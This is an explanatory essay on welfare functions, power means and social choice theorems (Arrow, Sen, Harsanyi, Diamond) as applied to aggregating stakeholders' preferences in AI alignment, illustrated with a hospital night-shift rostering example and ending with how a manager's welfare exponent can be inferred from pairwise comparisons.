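# Eliciting stakeholders' welfare functions for AI alignment, and choosing whose aggregation rule an AI system should follow

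## Welfare functions, aggregation rules and the people they cover

A welfare function is a formula that combines numbers for how well each member of a group fares into one number for the group. Economists and philosophers use these formulas to rank policies that help some people and harm others. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have adopted them because AI systems increasingly make decisions that affect more than one person. A developer who wants such a system to respect human preferences has to specify what it should do when those preferences conflict.

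Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule night shifts for three nurses, Maria, Tom and Yusuf, and the system must choose between two rosters, policy A and policy B. On a scale where higher is better, policy A is worth 9 to Maria, 4 to Tom and 1 to Yusuf, written (9, 4, 1). Policy B is worth 4 to each of them, or (4, 4, 4). Telling the system to follow the nurses' preferences does not settle the choice, because Maria prefers A, Yusuf prefers B and Tom is indifferent, so a vote ends in a tie. More information about the nurses would not help, since the system already has the exact value of each roster to each nurse. It still needs a rule for weighing the 5 points Maria gains under A against the 3 Yusuf loses.

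Maria, Tom and Yusuf are stakeholders, people affected by an AI system's decisions or asked by its developers to help set its objectives. The figures 9, 4 and 1 are utilities, each of which measures how good an outcome is for one person, or how good that person judges it to be. An aggregation rule, such as majority voting, is any way of combining individual utilities or preferences into one collective judgment. A welfare function is an aggregation rule that turns a list of utilities into a single number. Many welfare functions include welfare weights, which set how much each person's or group's utility counts. For example, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) scores a deployed model by a weighted sum of the welfare it brings each person, relying on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi for this form.

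### The power mean

Three welfare functions recur in this work. The utilitarian rule ranks outcomes by the sum of utilities, the Nash rule by their product, and the egalitarian rule by the utility of the worst-off person. All of them belong to one family, the power mean, which both Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, and *Optimal Voting* (2026) adopt as a general model of social welfare. For utilities u₁ to uₙ and welfare weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the formula is

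M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is a weighted average, which ranks outcomes exactly as the weighted sum does. At p = 0 the fraction 1/p has no value, and the formula's limit takes its place:

M = u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × … × uₙ^wₙ

As p falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the lowest utility on the list. With equal weights, the two rosters score as follows.

| Exponent p | Rule | Policy A (9, 4, 1) | Policy B (4, 4, 4) | Choice |
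|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | utilitarian | 4.67 | 4 | A |
| 1/2 | (no common name) | 4 | 4 | tie |
| 0 | Nash | 3.30 | 4 | B |
| minus infinity | egalitarian | 1 | 4 | B |

B scores 4 at every p, because everyone under B has 4. A's score drops as p falls, since a lower exponent gives small entries more influence, and it equals B's at exactly p = 1/2. The choice of exponent already matters in engineering. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues learned a separate reward function for each party from recorded comparisons, then optimised one shared system under utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian objectives.

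Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, derives the power-mean family from a list of conditions. Welfare should rise when somebody gains, should not depend on who has which utility, and should not jump when utilities change slightly. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same factor should not change the ranking of policies. A person who fares equally well under two policies, like Tom with 4 under either roster, should not affect the comparison between them. These conditions leave only power means and rescaled versions of them, and two more, about units and scale, rule out the rescaled versions. Cousins concludes that power means are effectively the only reasonable family. Much of this strong claim depends on the condition about unaffected people. Welfare functions built on the Gini index violate that condition because they weight people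 by their place in the order from worst-off to best-off, yet many economists use them.

The Pigou-Dalton principle adds a fairness condition that welfare should not fall when a change moves everyone's utility closer to the average without changing the average. For utilities, this requires p to be 1 or less. Above 1, the formula rewards inequality, and at plus infinity, welfare depends only on the best-off person's utility, a rule that *Optimal Voting* says largely represents unfairness.

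Much of machine learning, however, measures harms such as prediction errors, and for harms the exponent has the opposite effect. Suppose (9, 4, 1) and (4, 4, 4) were hours of lost sleep, so that the lower score is better. At minus infinity the formula returns the smallest harm, 1 against 4, and the roster in which Maria loses nine hours ranks first. At plus infinity it returns the largest, 9 against 4, and the even split ranks first. Cousins calls an aggregate of harms malfare, and proves that the fairness principle, reversed for harms, requires p of 1 or more. Subtracting each harm from a constant and treating the result as utility does not solve the problem, because the ranking can change except in the utilitarian and egalitarian cases. An exponent of 2 therefore gives the worst-off more weight if the numbers are harms but less if they are utilities.

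The numbers must also be comparable between people, in a way that depends on the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the utilitarian rule needs a common unit, so that one point for Maria is as large as one point for Yusuf, while the egalitarian rule needs comparable levels, so that it makes sense to call Yusuf worse off than Maria. If Yusuf had answered on a scale with twice as many points, the rosters would score (9, 4, 2) and (4, 4, 8), with sums of 15 and 16, and the utilitarian rule would switch to B. Doubling Yusuf's welfare weight produces the same switch, so nobody can tell a heavier weight from a longer scale in a weighted sum unless something outside the formula fixes the scale.

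The Nash rule avoids that problem, because doubling Yusuf's utilities doubles both products. But it depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every utility gives A a Nash score of 14.3 and B a score of 14, so the rule that chose B now chooses A.

### A person's utilities and a person's rule

Preference elicitation means learning what someone values by asking questions. The hospital could ask Yusuf how good each roster would be for him, and his answer would give his utilities. It could also ask him which roster is better for the three nurses together, perhaps without telling him which nurse he would be, and his answer would be evidence about the aggregation rule he favours. People may agree or disagree about how to divide shifts whether or not they want the same ones.

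A welfare function can be one person's opinion. Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, credits the economist Abram Bergson with the idea that each of us chooses the function's form by our own ethical or political judgments, so three nurses may well hold three different welfare functions.

In practice, people's answers mix their own welfare with their views about fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory (the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions), took a person's preferences to reflect both "tastes" in personal consumption and socially directed "values". Yusuf may rank B above A because he sleeps better under B, or because he thinks an even split is right. If his sense of fairness has already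 raised the number he gives B, applying an egalitarian rule as well counts fairness twice. A survey meant to recover the rule works better if it states the utilities itself and asks respondents only to judge between them.

Arrow's term "social welfare function" can also mislead. In his impossibility theorem, it means a function that takes a list of rankings and returns a ranking. The rankings contain no information about how strongly anyone prefers anything, or how one person's preference compares with another's. In the nurses' case, Arrow's inputs are the same whether A is worth 9 to Maria or 4.1. Most welfare functions in the alignment literature take numbers, so they can weigh a large gain against a small loss, but they also have the difficulties with units and zero points. The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to such numerical inputs in 1970.

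The usual tool for eliciting either utilities or rules is the pairwise comparison, a question that asks which of two options is better. Pardeshi and colleagues consider two ways to learn a decision maker's welfare function. The decision maker can either give each list of utilities a welfare score or say only which of two lists is better. They regard the second task as more natural, partly because past decisions can serve as answers. If a manager weighs the nurses equally and uses a power mean, picking (9, 4, 1) over (4, 4, 4) implies an exponent above one half. A manager who gives Maria more weight could make the same pick with a lower exponent, so one answer narrows the possibilities but doesn't show how much of the choice is due to the weights and how much to the exponent.

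Much of language models' behaviour comes from a different kind of comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, often by a criterion such as helpfulness. Developers pool these choices and fit a reward model, which scores responses so that the gaps between scores predict the annotators' choices. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, only the gap matters, so two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a response that scores one point higher than the other is chosen about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that this method is appealing because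 people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. They also point out that a single score treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth, so when people really do disagree, fitting the reward model aggregates their preferences by a rule that nobody chose. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe RLHF as largely sidestepping the question of how to reconcile people who differ.

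### Standing, measurement and aggregation

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) identifies questions that RLHF leaves open, including which humans judge the outputs, what criteria they use, and how developers combine their judgments. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes three decisions that face the designers of any AI system meant to follow a group's views. These are standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are), and aggregation (how to combine them). Evidence that an AI system follows "what people want" has to address all three, and researchers who handle one carefully can still handle another badly.

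Who has standing can matter more than the exponent p. Without Yusuf, the rosters become (9, 4) for A and (4, 4) for B. A is now at least as good for everyone who counts, so no setting of p favours B. In the power mean, excluding someone is equivalent to giving them a welfare weight of zero. Under the egalitarian rule, a weight can only determine whether a person is included, because the size of a positive weight doesn't affect the minimum.

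Baum illustrates the point with self-driving cars. Faster driving saves the occupants time, but slower driving saves energy, which is better for almost everyone else. Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how the car was programmed. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives standing only to them, however accurately it learns.

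The people whose interests count can also differ from those whose views count. Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone the system will affect as the stakeholder population, and note that small children and animals might need others to represent them because their preferences are hard to elicit. But developers have often collected feedback from workers they recruit through platforms such as Mechanical Turk or Upwork. These workers may have no stake in the decision, and developers may never ask the people with the largest stake.

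The choice of measurement method also matters, because the same person can give different answers to different instruments. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copies her driving will speed, while one that follows her view of how she should drive will save fuel, and either could be taken to reflect her true view. Research on how people value the future has a similar problem on a larger scale. A review of 41 studies, which Baum cites, found annual discount rates from minus 6 per cent, at which later benefits count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which later benefits count for nothing. Some of that spread came from the kinds of benefit involved, but much of it seems to have come from the method.

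Aggregating welfare functions with a power mean requires choosing an exponent and weights, but no exponent resolves some difficulties. One person may hold that nobody should ever pollute beyond a certain limit, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. If each refuses any trade-off, the measured strength of both views is infinite, and a power mean cannot weigh one against the other. Designers can cap the numbers, but the capped values misstate what both people believe.

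Baum argues that designers must settle these matters before the system starts to learn, because any later procedure for settling them would also require a prior decision about who takes part. For example, men voted to give American women the vote.

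## Theorems and arguments on whether one welfare function can represent diverse values

Suppose the hospital has decided whose preferences count and has measured them well. It still needs a formula that combines three conflicting sets of preferences into one. Economists have proved several theorems about when such a formula exists, which depends largely on what information it takes as input.

### Arrow's theorem

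Majority voting is the obvious candidate, but it can break down with only three voters. Suppose Maria, Tom and Yusuf rank three new rosters, X, Y and Z, like this:

| Nurse | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | X | Y | Z |
| Tom | Y | Z | X |
| Yusuf | Z | X | Y |

Maria and Yusuf prefer roster X to Y, Maria and Tom prefer Y to Z, and Tom and Yusuf prefer Z to X. Each roster loses to another by two votes to one, so none beats both of the others, and whoever sets the order of voting decides the result. If the nurses first vote between X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. If they start with Y and Z, Y wins and then loses to X.

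The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. Later writers mostly took particular voting rules and studied their properties. Arrow, in 1951, instead wrote down conditions that any acceptable rule should meet and asked which rules meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
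- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting violates social ordering, as the nurses' cycle shows. The Borda count, which pooled human feedback can resemble, violates independence. It gives a roster two points for each first place and one for each second, so all three rosters in the table tie on three points. The nurses might change their minds only about Y, so that Maria ranks the rosters Y, X, Z, Tom ranks them Z, X, Y, and Yusuf ranks them Y, Z, X. Z would then have three points and X two, even though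 no nurse has changed how they rank X against Z.

Relaxing the conditions helps less than one might hope. Suppose the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, so that X may tie with Y and Y with Z while X beats Z. Allan Gibbard showed that under every remaining rule an oligarchy has control, and each of its members can block any strict preference they oppose. One could also stop requiring the rule to handle every combination of rankings. Arrow accepted this for cases where some combinations never occur, as when people divide a good and each cares only about their own share. But majority voting does especially badly when people divide a good this way. However the three nurses split ten free weekends, one of them gets at least four, and the other two can outvote that person and take one each, so every split loses to another.

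### What comparisons between people allow

Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, attributes Arrow's impossibility result to a lack of information. Arrow followed the economists of his time in treating comparisons of utility between people as meaningless, so a rule in his framework cannot favour an exhausted nurse over a mildly inconvenienced one.

Sen proved in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid Arrow's impossibility if those strengths cannot be compared between people. Suppose the hospital knows that roster A is worth 9 to Maria and roster B is worth 4, but cannot compare her scale with anyone else's. Her unit and zero point are then arbitrary, so only the order of the two numbers is meaningful. With a third roster, the hospital could compare the size of two steps on her scale, but the independence condition forbids using a third roster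 to rank two others.

Comparisons between people do break it, and crude ones are enough. The egalitarian rule needs to know only who is worse off than whom. It always yields a ranking, respects unanimous strict preferences, has no dictator, and compares two rosters without looking at a third. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out which rules satisfy Arrow's conditions under each kind of comparison:

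| What one can compare between people | Rules that remain | Rules that also treat people alike |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | none |
| gains and losses | weighted sums | the unweighted sum |
| levels | the utility of one person, picked by identity or by rank | the utility at one fixed rank, such as the lowest |

If worse-off people must also count at least as much as better-off people, the fixed rank has to be the lowest, which gives the egalitarian rule. A hospital therefore adds utilities if it can compare only nurses' gains, and looks at the worst-off nurse if it can compare only their levels of utility. Utilitarians and egalitarians may disagree partly about what anyone can measure.

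Even when both levels and gains of utility can be compared across people, few rules are possible. Adding a constant to everyone's utility changes neither comparison, so the rule must treat a group in misery the same way as a group in luxury. The comparisons also stay the same when the scale is stretched, so the rule cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality increases. In Roberts's two-person example, if (10, 10) is exactly as good as (8, 14), it must also be exactly as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18).

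The Nash rule breaks this restriction. It ranks (10, 10) and (8, 12.5) equally, since both have a product of 100, but doubling the differences between them turns the second into (6, 15), with a product of 90. To use the Nash rule, or any power mean between the utilitarian and egalitarian extremes, the hospital also needs a meaningful zero, such as a level of well-being below which a nurse's life at work is intolerable. Roberts calls this ratio-scale comparability.

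### Why only power means remain

If utility has a meaningful zero, the only change of scale left is to multiply everyone's utility by the same factor. The proof in Cousins that only power means remain relies heavily on the requirement that such a change not affect the ranking.

The proof starts from four other conditions, including the one about unaffected people. Cousins credits all four to Sen and to Roberts's 1980 work. Any rule that meets them ranks policies by the average of f(u), where u is a person's utility and f is some increasing function. The requirement about common factors then restricts f to a logarithm or a power, a result Cousins takes from Gérard Debreu and William Gorman.

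For example, a rule that averages f(u) = −e^(−u), which strongly favours the worst-off, fails because its ranking can change with the unit of utility. Roster A, with utilities (9, 4, 1), averages −0.129 and roster B, with (4, 4, 4), averages −0.018, so B ranks first. Dividing every utility by ten changes only the size of the unit, but the averages become −0.661 and −0.670, so A ranks first.

The egalitarian rule is only a limit of the resulting family, because it violates the condition that welfare should rise when somebody gains. Raising Maria's utility from 9 to 10 under roster A leaves the lowest utility, and therefore egalitarian welfare, at 1. The conditions do not determine the exponent p, and none of them concerns risk.

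### Harsanyi's theorem

An AI system usually chooses among actions whose results are uncertain, and Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem concerns such choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the theorem as the usual technical argument in the alignment literature for having AI systems follow people's aggregate preferences.

The theorem has three assumptions. First, each person obeys the axioms of expected utility. This means that one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number, each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. Second, society, or the AI system acting for it, obeys the same axioms. Third, if everyone prefers one gamble to another, society does too. Society's utility for an outcome x must then be

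U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

with weights that stay the same for every outcome.

Harsanyi's version of the unanimity condition requires society to be indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Society's score for a gamble can therefore depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two, and so is society's score, because society obeys the same axioms. A function of the list that always has this halfway property is a weighted sum of the expected utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

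These assumptions don't determine the weights. Giving Maria a weight of 1 and her colleagues 0 satisfies all of them, since the system then agrees with any preference all three share. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial judge should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the group. For such a judge, roster A is a gamble worth 4.67 on average, and roster B is worth 4. But equal weights are meaningful only if the nurses' utilities are on a common scale, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

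The requirement that weights stay fixed rules out giving extra weight to the people most affected by each type of harm. A reader commenting on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* (coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should act on what humanity would want after reflection) gives an example. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and one for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. Because breast cancer mostly affects women and prostate cancer affects men, a designer doubles Alice's weight on breast cancer and Bob's on prostate cancer. The prostate cure now scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cure 30 + 150 = 180, although both people prefer the breast cure. Developers who weight people this way risk overriding a unanimous preference whenever a system has to compare harms of different types.

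### A lottery that everyone prefers

Harsanyi's theorem allows only weighted sums, while Cousins's conditions allow power means with any exponent p. The utilitarian rule (p = 1) satisfies both sets of conditions. Every other exponent violates Harsanyi's conditions, as a two-person case shows.

Suppose a coin toss will give Maria and Yusuf utilities of either (9, 1) or (1, 9), and the alternative is (4, 4) for certain. The toss gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so both prefer it. The Nash rule, written as a power mean, gives (9, 1) and (1, 9) a score of 3 each and (4, 4) a score of 4. Applied to final outcomes, it therefore selects (4, 4), even though both people prefer the toss.

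The toss and the sure outcome tie at p = 1/2, and the sure outcome scores higher at any lower exponent. Between 1/2 and 1, this toss scores higher, but the conflict returns if the sure outcome gives each nurse a little under 5, because (9, 1) scores below 5 at every exponent below 1. Above 1, (9, 1) scores above 5, so the rule can rank the toss above a sure outcome that both nurses prefer.

A designer can avoid overruling the nurses by applying the Nash rule to their expected utilities. The toss then counts as (5, 5), which ranks above (4, 4). But the social ranking violates the expected-utility axioms, because it places (4, 4) above each possible result of the toss and below the toss itself. If the toss results in (9, 1), the rule favours cancelling that result and going back to (4, 4), so a system that follows the rule needs a way to commit to its earlier decision.

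*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* treats the risk of overruling everyone as a decisive reason to use a weighted sum. One reader replies that a possible failure is no reason to reject a rule until we know how likely and how harmful it is. Large groups are seldom unanimous about a single decision, which supports the reader, but everyone can prefer the same alternative over a series of decisions. Suppose the scheduling system chooses every week between (4, 4) and an uneven roster, and the nurse who would benefit from the uneven roster changes from week to week. Applying the Nash rule each week gives both nurses 208 points over a year, while choosing the uneven roster each time gives them 260, so both would prefer the second system. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off nurse can avoid much of this loss by applying the Nash rule to the year's totals.

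The conflict also depends on what the numbers measure. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles, so they can differ from levels of well-being if people are cautious about gambling with their own well-being. Suppose 9, 4 and 1 are levels of well-being and both nurses judge gambles by the average square root of their own well-being. The toss is then worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 to each nurse, as is the sure outcome, so both are indifferent. A power mean of well-being with p = 1/2 also ranks the two options equally, because it ranks outcomes exactly as the sum of square roots does.

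Utilitarians can use this to answer the charge that they ignore equality. People's utilities already reflect their dislike of ending up badly off, so adding a term for equality counts that dislike twice. The answer works if society's concern for the worst-off should match people's caution about their own lives. An egalitarian can deny that the two should match, since nurses' enjoyment of risk does not obviously weaken Yusuf's claim to a decent roster.

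### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged the assumption that society should obey the expected-utility axioms. Suppose there is one good shift, and the nurse who gets it has a utility of 1 while the other has 0. Giving it to Maria, giving it to Yusuf and tossing a coin for it all produce a total of 1, so Harsanyi's society is indifferent between them. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both nurses a fair chance. An expected-utility maximiser can't rank the toss first, because it never strictly prefers a gamble to all of the gamble's possible results.

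Bargaining can lead to the same preference. A reader of the CEV essay imagines two agents who want incompatible things. Without an AI system, they would fight, and each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning everything. If the system makes one agent the winner, the other's chance falls to zero, whereas a coin toss gives each a 50 per cent chance. A system committed to leaving neither agent worse off in expectation must therefore strictly prefer the toss to either certain outcome, which the axioms forbid.

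The best utilitarian reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. If Yusuf minds losing the shift less when he had a real chance of getting it, losing after a toss might be worth 0.2 to him and losing by decree 0. If Maria feels the same, the toss totals 1.2, and preferring it is consistent with the axioms. But a designer who may add any feature of the procedure to the outcome can make almost any choice consistent with them, so the axioms constrain choices much less than they seemed to.

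A utilitarian can also reply that a society indifferent between three options is free to toss the coin, but this defence is weak because the indifference depends on an exact tie. If the shift is worth 1.01 to Maria and 1 to Yusuf, maximizing the sum gives her the shift every time. A scheduling system built on final utilities alone would do this unless its designers had measured how much the nurses care about being treated fairly.

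### Scales, beliefs and plural values

People may never agree on a scale for comparing their utilities, but Sen argues that rough agreement is often enough. For example, we can judge that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans combined lost, even without an exact scale. Under Sen's approach, called partial comparability, one accepts a range of possible scales and ranks one option above another when every scale in the range agrees.

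Between the original rosters, Maria gains 5 points under A and Yusuf gains 3 under B. If one of Yusuf's points is worth between half and one and a half of Maria's, A has the larger total. If it might be worth twice as much, B could have the larger total, and the system has to leave the question to people. Sen adds that the comparison can concern income, or what people are able to do and be, instead of feelings. That matters for surveys of stakeholders, because people who have long been deprived often adjust their desires to their circumstances and report less dissatisfaction than those circumstances warrant. Someone still has to choose what to compare, and people may disagree about that too.

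Differences in belief cause a separate problem. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to hold the same beliefs. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, and later Philippe Mongin, showed that when people differ in both their probabilities and utilities, a group that maximises expected utility cannot respect all unanimous preferences, except in special cases such as dictatorship.

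Suppose a new roster gives Maria 8 and Yusuf 0 if patient numbers rise, and the reverse if they fall, while the present roster gives each of them 5. Maria is 90 per cent sure that numbers will rise, and Yusuf is 90 per cent sure that they will fall. Each expects 7.2 from the new roster, so both want it. But its total is 8 whether numbers rise or fall, against 10 under the present roster, so it is worse on an unweighted sum whatever the probability of a rise. The nurses agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about patient numbers.

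In the discussion of the CEV essay, its author replies that an AI system could form a better estimate than anyone else and ask what people would want if they shared it. This works when evidence can settle the matter, but less well when people start from different assumptions that no evidence resolves. A designer can also limit the unanimity condition to choices where people agree on the probabilities, so the system need not adopt the new roster. Either way, it helps to ask stakeholders how good each outcome would be and to estimate the probabilities separately, because asking which policy they prefer mixes the two.

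Even one person's values may not all fit on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A utility function cannot represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and either one number is higher or the two are equal. They also cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

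Approximate utilities can still be useful, for example as ranges instead of single numbers. If Yusuf can say only that roster B is worth between 3 and 8 to him, B's total utility lies between 11 and 16, which could be above or below A's 14. But B's lowest utility is at least 3, compared with 1 for A, so the egalitarian rule still selects B. One person's incomplete preferences therefore don't always make the group's ranking incomplete. When they do, the hospital still has to publish a roster, and it is more honest for the system to report that the ranking is incomplete than to invent a number to complete it.

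### What elicited preferences measure

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to how developers use these theorems. They distinguish welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own well-being, from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social judgments. Elicited preferences, the ones a developer collects, may be either of these or judgments about something narrower, such as whether a text is harmful.

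In their example, a developer asks users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers is a fair way to estimate users' immediate enjoyment, but not to decide whether the model should have this ability, because the developer didn't ask about the law or the copyright holders. Ratings of harm are even further from welfare. If most annotators are insensitive to antisemitic tropes, a system that learns from the majority will reproduce those tropes, even if it follows the data faithfully.

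Concern for other people can also distort a sum. Suppose Tom, who does equally well under A and B, cares about Yusuf's well-being as much as his own and adds it to the number he reports. His figures become 5 for A and 8 for B. The totals change from 14 for A and 12 for B to 15 and 16, so B wins. Yusuf has in effect received double weight because he has a friend, an advantage that a nurse with no friends on the ward would not get.

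The natural reply is to ask about welfare and fairness separately, though Tom may find it hard to keep the two apart. Separating them also makes Harsanyi's argument harder to apply, because the two kinds of preference support different parts of it. A sum of welfare preferences clearly represents total well-being. But the case for never overruling a unanimous preference is strongest when people have taken everything into account, since a policy can make everyone better off even though they all think it is wrong.

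Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still treat elicited preferences as evidence about what matters, and they separate the rule a system uses from the standard by which people judge the results. Even a convinced utilitarian might give copyright holders a veto, or rely on annotators who have experienced a type of abuse, if doing so led to better outcomes than counting every answer equally. The objection is therefore stronger against summing whatever data are available than against using welfare functions at all.

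### Agreement in place of aggregation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nevertheless want to stop using aggregate preferences as the target of alignment. They propose a contractualist alternative, based on principles people could agree on despite wanting different things. Stakeholders would negotiate standards for each role an AI system fills. For example, a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would serve its user within limits that protect everyone else.

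Much of the case is practical. Inferring everyone's preferences and optimising for all of them at once is computationally intractable, and no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. Norms are easier to learn than the preferences of millions of people, and the public can debate a principle more easily than a set of weights.

People may also fail to agree on standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a system can follow the norms people would agree to if they bargained, and that each party can use its own system where that system's actions barely affect outsiders. They expect people to agree on norms far more readily than on a single scale for ranking all consequences. That seems right for rules against serious harm, where most people want roughly the same protection. It is less clear for scheduling. "Share the night shifts equally"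 is both a norm and an aggregation rule, and Maria may reject it for the same reason she rejects roster B.

Hypothetical bargaining also brings back some of the formal aggregation it was meant to replace. One standard model selects the agreement with the largest product of people's gains over what they would get without a deal. This is the Nash rule with its zero set at the no-deal outcome. The zero then has a clear meaning, but the result depends heavily on what happens without a deal. If the existing roster would stay in place and is worth 2 to each nurse, Yusuf can refuse roster A, which is worth 1 to him. He would not have this reason to refuse if the existing roster were worth 0 to everyone.

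The starting point may be unjust. A reader in the CEV discussion notes that a kidnapper would be worse off if the captive went free, so a rule against making anyone worse off would protect the kidnapper. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore ask for a fair starting position, and favour a stricter test that requires the system's goals to be justifiable to each stakeholder on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Under that test, the kidnapper could not reasonably object to the captive's release. But people will disagree about what is reasonable, so the designers will face another collective choice.

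### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose changing what developers collect from people. They argue that a preference ordering records what someone would choose but not why. A person who puts career before family looks the same in the data whether the motive is ambition or social pressure, and compulsive scrolling looks like a wish to scroll. When two groups rank free speech and content moderation in opposite orders, the data omit the reasons they might use to persuade each other.

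Plain text does not solve the problem either. If a student asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" does not determine whether it should supply them, refuse, or explain the underlying ideas. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which give values and norms an explicit structure without prescribing which ones people should hold. Such a model might admit only values that are part of living well, and exclude purely instrumental aims such as acquiring wealth. It might also require a norm to have a real role in a community's practices, or test whether a new value addresses something an older one missed.

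Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews participants about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, such as whether the response is kind or supportive. A survey of preferences would divide people over what to recommend, and a request for principles might produce slogans. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate may give similar answers about what they would pay attention to, which may leave an aggregation rule less disagreement to settle.

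A defender of welfare functions can accept most of this as advice about measurement. Edelman and colleagues are right that even an ordinary survey depends on some theory of value, because nobody can ask about every pair of options and somebody has to decide which comparisons are informative. But a model that separates real values from passing tastes gives considerable power to whoever decides which is which, and a stakeholder whose concern is classed as a passing taste loses standing on that question. When two values conflict, Edelman and colleagues suggest looking for a third that explains when each should take priority, as respect for one's listener might do for honesty and tact. But better reasons do not make more good shifts available, and Maria and Yusuf may agree on every value involved and still want the same weekend off. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly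 theoretical, with few implementations.

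## How a welfare function can be recovered from comparisons

The conditions that single out power means do not determine the exponent p or the welfare weights. A hospital could set both itself, or it could try to recover them from the judgments of someone whose sense of fairness it trusts. Each judgment about which of two rosters is better rules out some welfare functions. The number of judgments needed depends mainly on whether the hospital already knows the weights and on how reliably people answer.

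### How one answer bounds the exponent

Suppose the hospital asks Priya, a ward manager who works no night shifts, which rosters are better for Maria, Tom and Yusuf together. She weights the three nurses equally, and her welfare function is a power mean with p = −0.5. The hospital knows that the weights are equal but doesn't know p. It states the nurses' utilities in each question, so that her answers depend only on how she combines them.

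Every question compares an uneven roster with the even roster (4, 4, 4). The even roster scores 4 at every exponent p, while the score of an uneven roster rises with p, as Pardeshi and colleagues prove. The uneven roster can therefore score higher than the even one only when p is above a threshold, which the hospital can calculate. For (9, 4, 1) the threshold is p = 1/2, because the square roots 3, 2 and 1 average 2, the square root of 4. For (8, 4, 2) it is p = 0, because both rosters have a product of 64. For (6, 4, 3) it is p = −1, because the reciprocals 1/6, 1/4 and 1/3 average 1/4, the reciprocal of 4. Priya's exponent lies above the threshold if she picks the uneven roster and below it if she picks the even one.

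| Roster offered against (4, 4, 4) | Threshold | Its score at p = −0.5 | Priya's choice | Range left for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 4, 1) | 1/2 | 2.68 | (4, 4, 4) | below 1/2 |
| (8, 4, 2) | 0 | 3.70 | (4, 4, 4) | below 0 |
| (6, 4, 3) | −1 | 4.08 | (6, 4, 3) | between −1 and 0 |

The hospital can already settle many decisions with an interval this wide. For p between −1 and 0, the roster (9, 4, 1) scores from 2.20 to 3.30, so the hospital can infer that Priya would choose an even roster that each nurse values at 3.5 over this one, but not an even roster that each values at 2. It needs to ask her another question only when the even roster's value falls within that range.

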